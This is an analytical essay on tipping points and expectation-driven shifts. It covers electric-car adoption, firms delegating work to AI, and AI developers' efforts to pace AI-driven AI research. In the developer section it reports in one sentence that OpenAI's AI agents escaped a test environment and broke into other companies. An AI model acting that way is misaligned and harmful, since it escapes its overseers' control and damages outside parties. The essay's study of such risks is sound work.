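Researchers have much better data on the shift to electric cars, one of the few social changes in which they have looked for critical slowing down. The shift involves some complementarity, because batteries get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them, and drivers benefit from chargers built for others.

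*Changes detectable in other social data?* (2023), part of the Global Tipping Points Report, used data from Auto Trader, a British website that mostly advertises second-hand cars. Five events between 2020 and 2022 briefly raised the share of advert views that went to electric cars. According to the report, interest took longer to return to normal after each successive event, and took about six times as long after the last as after the first.

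*Early opportunity signals of a tipping point* (Boulton, Buxton and Lenton, 2025) gives a fuller and more cautious analysis. It reports a clear increase only after the second event, in November 2020, and measures the sixfold rise from that event to the fifth, in June 2022. With only five events, Boulton and colleagues could not tell whether the trend was statistically significant. They also found that autocorrelation and variance rose over the whole period, with Kendall's τ of 0.76 and 0.89. Randomly reordered data seldom produced trends this strong.

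The return times may also be longer because the later events were of a different kind. The first two events were government announcements about a future ban on new petrol cars, while the last three were fuel shortages or sharp price rises. An announcement may be in the news for a few days, but high fuel prices can last for weeks, and people may keep looking at electric cars while prices stay high. Boulton and colleagues argue that measuring each return relative to the size of its spike controls for differences between events, but this does not control for how long the cause of the spike lasts.

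Variance is hard to interpret here because, as in the model of varied offices, fluctuations grow as the share rises from near zero. Three of the five spikes also fell in the last two years of data, and the indicators were calculated over a two-year window. Boulton and colleagues still found significant increases after filtering out the spikes.

They also looked at separate price ranges. Views of electric cars priced between £10,000 and £20,000 appeared to pass a tipping point in December 2022, after both indicators had risen. But they chose price ranges that appeared to tip, which raises the problem of selected records, and the trends within price ranges were generally not significant. Second-hand electric cars also became cheaper, because many came off three-year leases from March 2023 and added to the supply.

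Bifurcation-induced tipping fits this case best if petrol cars formed a separate stable state that falling costs removed. The advert data cannot establish this, because a market of very different buyers could also move smoothly to electric cars, and its recovery rate could fall for a time without any fold bifurcation.

Sales data add some support for tipping. University of Exeter's *‘Tipping point’ to electric vehicles reached in Europe and China* describes a study of 32 countries from 2016 to 2023. Before the pandemic, fluctuations in the market shares of conventional cars became larger and slower, as critical slowing down predicts. The researchers conclude that the growth of electric cars in China and Europe now sustains itself. They credit combinations of subsidies and rules that required manufacturers to sell electric cars.

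They expected electric cars to reach price parity in these two markets only between 2025 and 2028. If growth became self-sustaining before then, purchase prices alone do not explain the shift. Subsidies and lower running costs may help explain it, but so may expectations, because manufacturers have to plan factories years before a ban takes effect. The dates of investment decisions could show whether manufacturers moved before sales and costs justified it.

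Differences in electric vehicle shares between countries can so far be explained without expectations. Center on Global Energy Policy's *What the global electric vehicle market signals for US automakers and policymakers* reports high shares in Norway, Sweden and Denmark and low shares in much of southern and eastern Europe. It attributes the lag to lower incomes, greater sensitivity to purchase prices and, in Italy, expensive electricity. The evidence for two equilibria would be stronger if two markets with similar incomes, prices and policies stayed at very different shares, or if a share remained high after subsidies ended.

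Forward-looking behaviour can also distort early warning signals. Global Tipping Points' *Early warning signals in social-ecological systems* (2023) warns that autocorrelation in social media posts may rise simply because people expect a holiday or other event. Boulton and colleagues add that a sudden worldwide ban on petrol cars could move the market too fast for any signal to appear.

### Human responses that mute a warning

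People's reactions to a decline can also make a coming shift harder to detect. *Early warning signals of regime shifts in coupled human–environment systems* (Bauch et al., 2016) compared a forest model with and without human responses, using data on old-growth forests in Oregon. When the model included human responses, support for conservation could rise when the forest was under threat, which weakened the usual warning signals.

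An observer measures the forest's own recovery together with people's efforts to restore it. Suppose the forest's own recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.1, while a quick human response always adds 0.5. The measured rate then falls only from 1.5 to 0.6. If people stop responding, it drops immediately to 0.1, with no gradual trend to warn of the drop.

Bauch and colleagues also found that similar warning signals came before a collapse of the forest and before a shift to widespread conservation, so a warning could be ambiguous. In some cases, the forest stayed close to collapse indefinitely because people became complacent when it seemed safe and acted only when it was in danger.

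*Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere*, a review of such models, reports that social signals often predict a shift much better than environmental ones. This is a reason to survey what each office expects the others to do, as well as to count how many delegate. Such a survey could give advance notice of a shift if expectations change gradually, but not if they all change on the day an article appears.

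## Delegation to AI by firms and workers

The offices that review contracts are a small example of a larger shift. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state through many separate decisions to rely on AI, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. People steer all three partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. Companies also need workers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives both a reason to serve human interests. AI that can do the same work would weaken that reason.

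Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become "effectively irreversible", which matches part of the definition of tipping. They do not claim that it begins at a threshold, but they list possible thresholds and tipping points among the open research questions and call for early warning indicators of dangerous feedback loops. A change can be hard to undo even if no threshold is crossed. For example, if a profession trains slightly fewer people each year, there may be nobody left who can do the work after 20 years.

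Two of the pressures to delegate work to AI differ in whether they depend on expectations. Competition requires no beliefs about the future, because a firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind firms that don't. Anticipatory disinvestment depends partly on expectations, because firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the takeover more likely.

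*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios, noting that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This matters because, as with the offices, a switch is certain only if progress goes far enough.

Whether expectations could set off a large shift to AI depends on whether one firm's delegation raises other firms' gains from delegating enough to create two stable outcomes, whether firms look further ahead than the time they take to switch, and how hard it is to switch back.

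### Whether one firm's automation makes it pay for others

Strong competition does not by itself create two stable outcomes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model *N* competing firms that can each replace any share of their workers with AI. Replacing a worker saves the firm an amount *s*. But workers are also customers, so their lost income reduces the industry's sales by ℓ, and each firm bears an equal part of that loss, ℓ/*N*. Each further replacement is also harder than the last. The gain from replacing one more worker is

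*s* − ℓ/*N* − *kα*,

where *α* is the share of workers the firm has already replaced and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty grows.

The other firms' choices do not appear in this expression. When a rival automates, a firm loses the same sales whether or not it automates too. In the notation used for the offices, *b* is zero. Each firm therefore has one best level of automation, whatever the others do. Better communication would not help, because every firm would gain by breaking an agreement to hold back.

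The outcome can still be bad for all the firms. Suppose that AI costs 30 per cent of the wage, and that workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30 per cent of the income they lose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms with many competitors then automate twice as much as would be best for them jointly. However, automation rises smoothly as AI gets cheaper. If *k* were zero, automation would jump from zero to complete at a certain cost of AI, but a small rise in that cost would reverse the jump, so this would not be tipping either.

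In some markets, a rival's automation may reduce a firm's gain from automating, because a rival that cuts its prices and takes customers leaves the firm with less work to automate.

Banerjee and Wang reach a different result from similar assumptions. In their model, a firm that keeps its full team and gives it AI earns more from each extra customer than a firm that replaces part of its team, because people customise and check the work. The full team also costs more, so it needs enough customers to pay for itself. When many firms automate, local workers have less to spend and customers become scarce. One firm's automation then does raise other firms' gain from automating, so widespread replacement of workers and widespread use of full teams with AI can both be stable.

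This happens only within a narrow range. In Banerjee and Wang's central example, two equilibria exist only if automating means cutting between 35.9 and 39.2 per cent of the team. With smaller cuts every firm keeps its team, and with larger ones every firm automates. If wages fall as firms automate, teams become cheaper to keep, and the lower limit rises to as much as 37.9 per cent in the cases they tabulate. The range also shrinks if displaced workers quickly find other local jobs. Banerjee and Wang present these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate.

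Their formulas also show that expectations could make little difference to when a wave of automation starts. Suppose that firms can revise every two years on average, discount at 5 per cent and pay nothing to switch. Applied to the central example with fixed wages, the formulas imply that a self-fulfilling wave could start from full teams once the cut reached 37.5 per cent, whereas backward-looking firms would wait until 39.2 per cent. If better AI raised the possible cut by 5 percentage points a year, expectations would bring the wave forward by about four months.

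Differences between firms probably remove even this range. At a cut of 37.5 per cent, the complementarity *b* is 3.4 per cent of a full team's payroll. Under Gordon and colleagues' condition, two stable outcomes then exist only if the standard deviation of firms' individual circumstances is below about 1.6 per cent of payroll. With the strongest feedback that Banerjee and Wang consider, this limit rises only to about 4 per cent. The gains from AI could easily differ by more than that between two law firms in the same street.

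Direct dealings between firms are a more promising source of complementarity. Kulveit and colleagues cite a scenario by Critch and Russell in which fully automated companies prefer to trade with each other because they can close deals faster. A company that keeps people in the process then loses more business as others automate, and could win it back by automating too. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

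According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 39.7 per cent of businesses in the information sector and 33.9 per cent in finance used AI in early May 2026, and neither share had changed significantly since December. Strong complementarity would tend to push each group of similar firms towards nobody or everybody using AI. The intermediate shares are therefore weak evidence that firms vary and mostly follow their own costs, though each sector mixes many professions, some of which could be near either extreme.

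### Acting on what AI may do later

Some employers already cut jobs before AI can do the work. *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* (Davenport and Srinivasan, 2026) describes a survey of executives which suggests that companies are reducing headcount because of what AI might soon be able to do. *Executives are cutting jobs for an AI future that hasn't fully arrived*, in Tom's Hardware, describes a survey by the consultancy Mercer in which 99 per cent of chief executives expected AI and automation to reduce headcount at least somewhat within two years. Only 32 per cent of executives thought their organisations combined people and AI effectively.

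A company can lay people off in less than two years, so firms seem to look far enough ahead when they cut staff. Rebuilding a workflow around AI may take them longer than that.

But these executives are forecasting the technology, *z*, while a self-fulfilling switch requires forecasts of what other firms will do. Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, is a rare example of an executive who publicly made both. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recount that Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Dorsey said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. His prediction would have worked as a coordinating signal if other companies cut jobs because they believed it about one another, but their cuts would be ordinary diffusion if they found the same savings for themselves.

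It is also unclear how many of these layoffs have much to do with AI. Fortune (2026) reported that 14,000 job cuts at Amazon and 1,700 at the chip-equipment maker ASML appeared to result from trimming bureaucracy rather than directly from automation. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. According to Angelo (2026), 80 per cent of the companies had reduced their workforce, but the reductions were not associated with higher returns.

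The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares their answers with actual use from 2023 to 2026. Adoption was slower than businesses expected at first, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to their forecasts. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* puts the average forecast error at less than 2 percentage points, with large differences between industries.

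A sudden change in what firms expected of one another would have produced a large error in one direction. The short period of unexpectedly fast growth is the only possible example, and better AI models could explain it equally well. The survey covers each business's own plans but not what it expects of its competitors, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

Firms may also revise their staffing at the same time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports a finding by Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs that companies have historically waited for downturns to make automation layoffs. In the model, offices review their decisions at random times, so the share that delegates changes gradually. If most firms waited for a recession to replace staff, employment could fall abruptly in a month when neither AI nor anyone's view of other firms had changed.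 The cause would be a shared shock, although the fall would look like a coordinated switch. As with the supplier's subsidy, measuring recovery beforehand would give no warning of it.

### The cost of going back

Banerjee and Wang point out that firms rent AI by use, so they can stop paying for it when they have no orders. With a team, firms have to recruit and train people and pay them regularly. Most of the cost of going back from AI to a team therefore comes from rebuilding the team.

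This cost can lead a firm to keep a disappointing AI system even if no other firm influences it. Suppose that rebuilding a team costs as much as its members earn in a year, and that the interest rate is 5 per cent. A firm that expects conditions to stay the same will rebuild only if relying on AI costs it more than 5 per cent of the team's pay each year.

A high cost of going back makes a self-fulfilling switch less likely, because firms hesitate to join a movement they might have to reverse. Banerjee and Wang's central example assumes a cut of 37.5 per cent, with the same two-year revisions and 5 per cent discounting. Their formula implies that if cutting and rebuilding together cost more than about 87 per cent of a year's pay for the staff involved, no starting point allows both a self-fulfilling wave of automation and a self-fulfilling return to full teams. Severance, lost experience and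 retraining could plausibly cost that much.

When many firms in a profession delegate, the cost of going back falls at first and rises later. In the first years after widespread layoffs, a firm that wants its team back can hire from many experienced people who are out of work. If nobody trains beginners for a decade, those people will have retired or moved on without being replaced, and rebuilding will be expensive for every firm. Anticipatory disinvestment could therefore create a strong complementarity that was absent when the first firms delegated.

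Evidence on these costs is thin. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a job and that workers aged 35 and over suffer most. This shows lasting harm to workers, but not that employers would struggle to rehire them. Researchers writing in Fortune (2026) found that job cuts worsen employees' attitudes to AI, which are among the best predictors of whether AI makes a firm more productive. Firms that cut jobs first may therefore have more reason to reverse the cuts.

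Allwork.Space (2026) also reports that more than a third of business leaders were not confident that they could quickly shut down an AI system if it caused harm. There seem to be no public statistics on how many firms have taken tasks back from AI, which would be the most direct test.

### What the adoption figures count

Most public statistics measure the use of AI, and the results depend heavily on whom researchers ask and what they count as use. The Census Bureau surveys businesses, while Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* summarises the polling company's surveys of employees. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports on the Real-Time Population Survey of adults aged 18 to 64. The consultancy McKinsey asks companies about profits in *The state of AI in 2026*. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Goldman Sachs's count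 of layoffs that companies blame on AI.

| Survey or count | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20%, December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53%, August 2026 |
| Gallup | US employees who use AI at work every day | 16%, August 2026 |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Employed US adults who use generative AI for work | 45.2%, May 2026 |
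| McKinsey | Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37%, August 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs | Layoffs that companies attribute to AI | 208,000, May 2023 to October 2026 |

The Census figure for AI use had reached about a quarter of businesses by December 2026, according to Lichtenberg. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, with 69 per cent of firms actively using AI.

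None of these figures measures *x*, the share that delegates. An employee who asks an AI system to improve an email and then sends it has used AI but delegated very little. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring delegation in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which analyses about 117,000 responses to a special set of Census questions. Of the firms that used AI, 66 per cent said it only helped people with their tasks. Since 18 per cent of firms were using AI at the time, at most about 6 per cent of all firms were using it to replace tasks or create new ones. Among those that had replaced tasks, 71 per cent had replaced only a small number.

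The number of business functions in which a firm uses AI may be a better measure of delegation. In the regressions in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, falls in employment are associated with AI use in more functions and with more investment in operations. Workers' own use of AI for tasks has no significant association with these falls once both factors are controlled for. Only 2 per cent of firms reported any AI-related fall in employment.

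In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. This would explain the gap between use and deeper change. Other figures are consistent with their argument. In May 2026, Gallup found that only 14 per cent of employees at organisations that had adopted AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. McKinsey's figure for effects on profit did not rise from its previous survey.

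In the model of identical offices, slow organisations have a low *δ*, which weakens the influence of expectations. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, firms should respond more to present costs and less to guesses about what other firms will do. Their argument does not rule out two stable outcomes, because it does not concern the strength of complementarity.

### Too little data for a warning

An analyst looking for critical slowing down would probably start with the Census series, which has appeared every two weeks since October 2023. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed the question from AI use "in producing goods or services" to use in any business function, which leaves about 27 comparable observations by December 2026. The survey divides its businesses into six panels that answer in turn, so successive figures come from different firms. With a response rate of around 10 per cent,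 each figure is based on roughly 20,000 answers, and sampling error alone moves it by about 0.3 percentage points. If real fluctuations are no larger than that, the measured autocorrelation will be only half the true value.

The main problem is that the record is short compared with the time firms take to recover, and asking more often would not solve it. When a recovery rate κ is estimated from a record of *T* years, its standard error is roughly √(2κ/*T*), however many observations the record contains. The varied, forward-looking offices recover at 0.44 a year when *z* = −0.40. Three years of perfect data would give a standard error of 0.54, larger than the rate itself. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take almost 90 years of data. The series could be informative only if real firms returned to their old practice within weeks.

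Gallup's series is no better for this purpose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 21 per cent of employees used AI at least a few times a year in 2023, when Gallup began asking. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives 45 per cent for the third quarter of 2025, and a year later the share was 53 per cent. These few quarterly figures mostly show a rising trend, with no stable level from which to measure small departures.

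Goldman's count of layoffs attributed to AI depends on the reasons that companies choose to give, so a fall may mean that they now prefer to blame the economy. The count averages about 5,000 a month, but was only around 1,200 in October 2026 (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). It also adds up events, whereas a recovery rate describes how quickly a state, such as the level of staffing, returns to normal.

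### Routine tasks, shared workflows and staffing

For routine tasks, the evidence supports steady diffusion more than any kind of tipping. Bonney and colleagues found that workers use generative AI mostly to write or edit, search for information and analyse documents. Someone who uses AI to draft a letter faster benefits whether or not anyone else uses it, and can go back to drafting by hand the next day. Because complementarity is low and reversal is easy, use should follow price and quality. This is the firmest of the conclusions, and the gradual rise in Gallup's figures fits it.

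Shared standards and workflows are the best candidates for an expectation-driven switch, because offices have good reason to forecast what their clients, courts and suppliers will do before committing to a new system. So far the evidence for such a switch is limited to models and plausible stories, because nobody has measured how much one office's benefit from adopting a system depends on others adopting it. Wide differences between offices could still make the change gradual. The Census Bureau publishes results by subsector and for the 25 largest metropolitan areas, so researchers could apply the same test as for electric cars and look for similar places that stay at very different levels of AI use.

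Several mechanisms probably affect staffing. Each firm's own savings and forecasts about AI explain most of the reported cuts without any coordination between firms, and a recession could concentrate many more cuts in a few months. Both claims have moderate support. It is far less certain whether firms could later reverse the cuts, because that depends on how many people still learn the work. Cutting training too quickly could also cause rate-induced tipping through a shortage of qualified checkers, as in the earlier example. Public adoption surveys would not reveal this shortage, since a firm running out of checkers and one with plenty would both report using AI.

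## Delegation by AI developers and governments

Thousands of firms decide separately how much work to leave to AI, so no single decision matters much to the other firms. By contrast, a few large AI developers decide how much AI research to leave to AI systems, and a few large states decide how much administrative or military work to leave to them.

### When one actor can start a switch

Suppose that five developers can each hold back from letting AI improve AI, and that they have the same payoffs as the identical offices, with holding back in place of delegating. With *b* = 1 and *z* = −0.2, a developer that holds back alone loses 0.2. Each of the other four then sees a quarter of its rivals holding back and would gain 0.05 by joining, so a single move carries the group past its hilltop. At *z* = −0.4 it takes two moves, because each of the remaining three developers then sees half of its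 rivals holding back.

A push of this size takes a coincidence or a shared shock in a crowd, but among five developers any single move is a large shock, and the developer making it can foresee the effect. At *z* = −0.2, a developer may go first without any shared signal because the others will have a reason to follow. At *z* = −0.4, it has to believe that a second developer will follow before it goes first, and a public announcement could create that belief.

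With so few actors, critical slowing down would also be very hard to detect. If each of the five tried holding back and then gave up once every ten years, an analyst would see one such episode every two years on average. Estimating the average return time to within 20 per cent requires about 25 episodes, or 50 years of observation.

### Whether going ahead is dominant

Developers already delegate much of their research to AI. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that in November the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Developers have yet to decide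 whether to let AI systems build their successors without human intervention. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the systems cannot do this yet but may be able to soon.

Restraint is a coordination problem if each developer would hold back as long as the others did. If a developer would go ahead even if the others held back, going ahead is a dominant strategy, and changing expectations cannot slow the group down.

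*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that accelerating is the dominant strategy for AI developers. If rivals hold back, a developer that accelerates may capture the whole market, and if they accelerate, a developer that holds back becomes obsolete. By contrast, *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the danger of superintelligence changes the payoffs for states racing to build it. Each state would then prefer mutual restraint to winning a race, but would still race if the other did. This is a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that racing is dominant, partly because racing makes opponents more likely to race.

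The disagreement is therefore about how large the danger is and who bears it. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player earns 1.4 more per round by choosing unsafe development, whether the other player is safe (2.4 instead of 1) or unsafe (2 instead of 0.6). Complementarity is zero, and unsafe development is the dominant choice in every round. But unsafe choices build up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe earn 59 each, while two who are always unsafe earn 68 each if they escape that loss and nothing if they don't. If the risk exceeds about 13 per cent, two safe players have higher expected earnings than two unsafe ones.

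*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how the same level of risk can produce two equilibria. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. At low risk, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and at high risk racing no longer is.

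The boundaries are easy to calculate if the risk is a constant *h* per year whenever the frontier is ahead of safety. Let a firm's own development at full speed raise its profit at rate α, and its rival's lower it at rate β. Pacing becomes an equilibrium when both firms do better pacing together than racing together:

*h* = (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Racing is harder to end. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the risk by stopping, because the rival keeps advancing the frontier. Only a firm in the lead can reduce it alone, and it will do so only if the added safety is worth more than the growth it gives up, which is the case when *h* exceeds (1 − *g*)α. The table gives both boundaries for the illustrative values α = 0.4 and β = 0.2 a year.

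| Speed of safety, as a share of full development speed | Pacing is an equilibrium above a yearly risk of | Racing is an equilibrium below a yearly risk of |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

In the middle row, a risk of 0.15 allows either outcome, so a change in what the firms expect of each other could switch them from racing to pacing. News that raised the risk to 0.25 would end the racing equilibrium by itself. Nobody has measured the real risk, and developers may disagree about it. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own lost profits. They note that firms that cared about harm to others would pace more readily.

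In their pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. So if a lagging firm, such as a Chinese laboratory some months behind, keeps racing, that does not prove that coordination has failed.

### Conditional promises

Most of the developers' statements in 2026 were conditional. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They describe each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and ask the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that the letter seeks mechanisms for later coordination and does not ask anyone to slow down now.

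Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which going ahead is dominant. The letter's wording fits a trust dilemma just as well, since a developer that slows down alone loses in both. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Common knowledge is useful in a trust dilemma, much as the poll of preferences was in Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, but it cannot change the choice of a developer for whom going ahead is dominant.

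OpenAI then appealed for someone to slow the race, as Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Three days later, on 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In the first step the essay proposes, Anthropic would act by itself and give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The second step depends on other companies in democratic countries, and the third on other governments. The four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

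This looks like a signal that coordinated expectations, but the developers had also received the same bad news. In July, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies. Amodei cites that incident and the growing role of AI in building AI as the two reasons for the proposal. The developers could have each raised their estimate of the risk and reached the same view separately, with the essay affecting only the day they declared it.

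The White House accord of 29 September committed the companies to much less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement by six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. The accord is evidence that developers will accept scrutiny if their rivals do, but not that they will accept a slower pace. Scrutiny could still make a later promise to slow down easier to check.

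On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while still opposing a pause. The essay proposes a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own. It would accept a wait four to six times as long if the law bound everyone, which roughly indicates how much its restraint depends on what other developers do. The Straits Times attributes the shorter period to commercial pressure, while Amodei presents it as an experiment that may grow longer.

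The replies were friendly, but VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, describe none in which another company adopted a waiting period. They report that OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits on how capable AI may become, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a global pact to keep humans in control, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft called regulation unavoidable. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that a day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the gains in its Gemini models.

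### What public statements cannot show

A developer benefits when its rivals slow down, whatever it plans to do itself. It would therefore call for a general slowdown whether it meant to take part or to go ahead while its rivals waited, so others cannot tell from the call alone which it intends.

Critics have suggested motives of the second kind. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei proposed slowing the race when his company was winning it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the rules and small ones cannot. These motives are possible but do not settle the matter either, because a leader is also the only actor in Fudenberg and Koh's model that can reduce the risk alone.

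Actions that require sacrifice are stronger evidence of commitment than statements are. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, paused the general release of new frontier models and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that the training delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, but considers this a slight underestimate. If both are right, Anthropic made a real commercial sacrifice that delays dangerous capabilities only slightly.

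Pausing releases could weaken coordination. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. If a company stops releasing models but keeps using them internally, others have more difficulty telling what those models can do. Evaluators inside the company would offset this only if their findings reached rivals.

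Amodei also describes an incentive for restraint. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This would be a form of complementarity among developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, and that doing so also draws others into the race for capability.

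The most direct evidence would be how a developer acts when it can verify that its rivals have slowed down. As of early December 2026, no developer had been in that position.

### A forecast that moved suddenly

Expectations about the technology can also change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every author thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

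Such a jump can reflect a steady change of mind over several months, which appears as a single step because the group publishes forecasts at intervals. Forecasts of this kind are also sensitive to a few inputs. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) put their own estimate of AI's progress in choosing experiments into the group's model, which moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028.

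There is no evidence that developers acted on the update. The employees' letter and Amodei's first essay came before it, and the second essay continues the first. Like the predictions of the executives who cut jobs early, the update is about the technology, not what developers expect of one another. A developer that expects powerful AI sooner may also expect its rivals to hurry, but a published forecast does not show whether this has happened.

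### Oversight that starts late

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-moving tree. If AI capabilities advance much faster than the institutions overseeing them adapt, rate-induced tipping is a plausible mechanism.

*TasteVal* provides one measure of how fast AI capability is growing. Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight open-ended research tasks. Each model or expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran the experiments for all of them. A model's score is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a given result, divided by the computing time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, scored 2.3. The leading models' score has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025.

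Legislation is slower, and most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That is six doublings, or a 64-fold increase if the trend continued. The 95 per cent range for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which implies an increase of 12-fold to about 1,500-fold. The choice of measure matters even more, because the quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, doubled only every 14.6 months and would grow by a factor of about 2.4 in 18 months. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback, which probably favours AI.

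These figures illustrate a lag, but they are not enough to estimate a critical rate. That would require knowing how fast oversight can improve when it falls behind, which nobody has measured. Efficiency in choosing experiments cannot be compared with that speed because it does not measure oversight. A fixed starting delay does not show how fast oversight recovers, since a regulator that starts 18 months late might catch up quickly or never.

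A growing gap also doesn't imply tipping unless there is a hilltop to cross. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium has one. Firms that are level with each other pause if they are not too far ahead of safety, but beyond a certain gap they race, and the gap keeps growing. The firms' incentives cause this, since safety advances at a constant speed. Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety work suggests that, at least for now, the pull to close the gap gets stronger as the gap grows. The pull would instead weaken if evaluators spent so much time on urgent incidents that they stopped developing better tests, like the experienced checkers who have no time to train anyone.

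Some oversight can start sooner. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies agreed in the September accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline is three months, or one doubling, after the signing.

A waiting period instead slows the growth of AI capability. Lifland's modelling suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of wide distributions. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so such a slowdown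 would probably require an international agreement.

### Administrative and military tasks

Publicly known cases of government delegation are mostly small and administrative. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* (2025) describes software that a White House cost-cutting team used to pick contracts to cancel. The software flagged more than 2,000 contracts and got the value of many badly wrong. Its programmer told ProPublica that nobody should act on the output without checking it.

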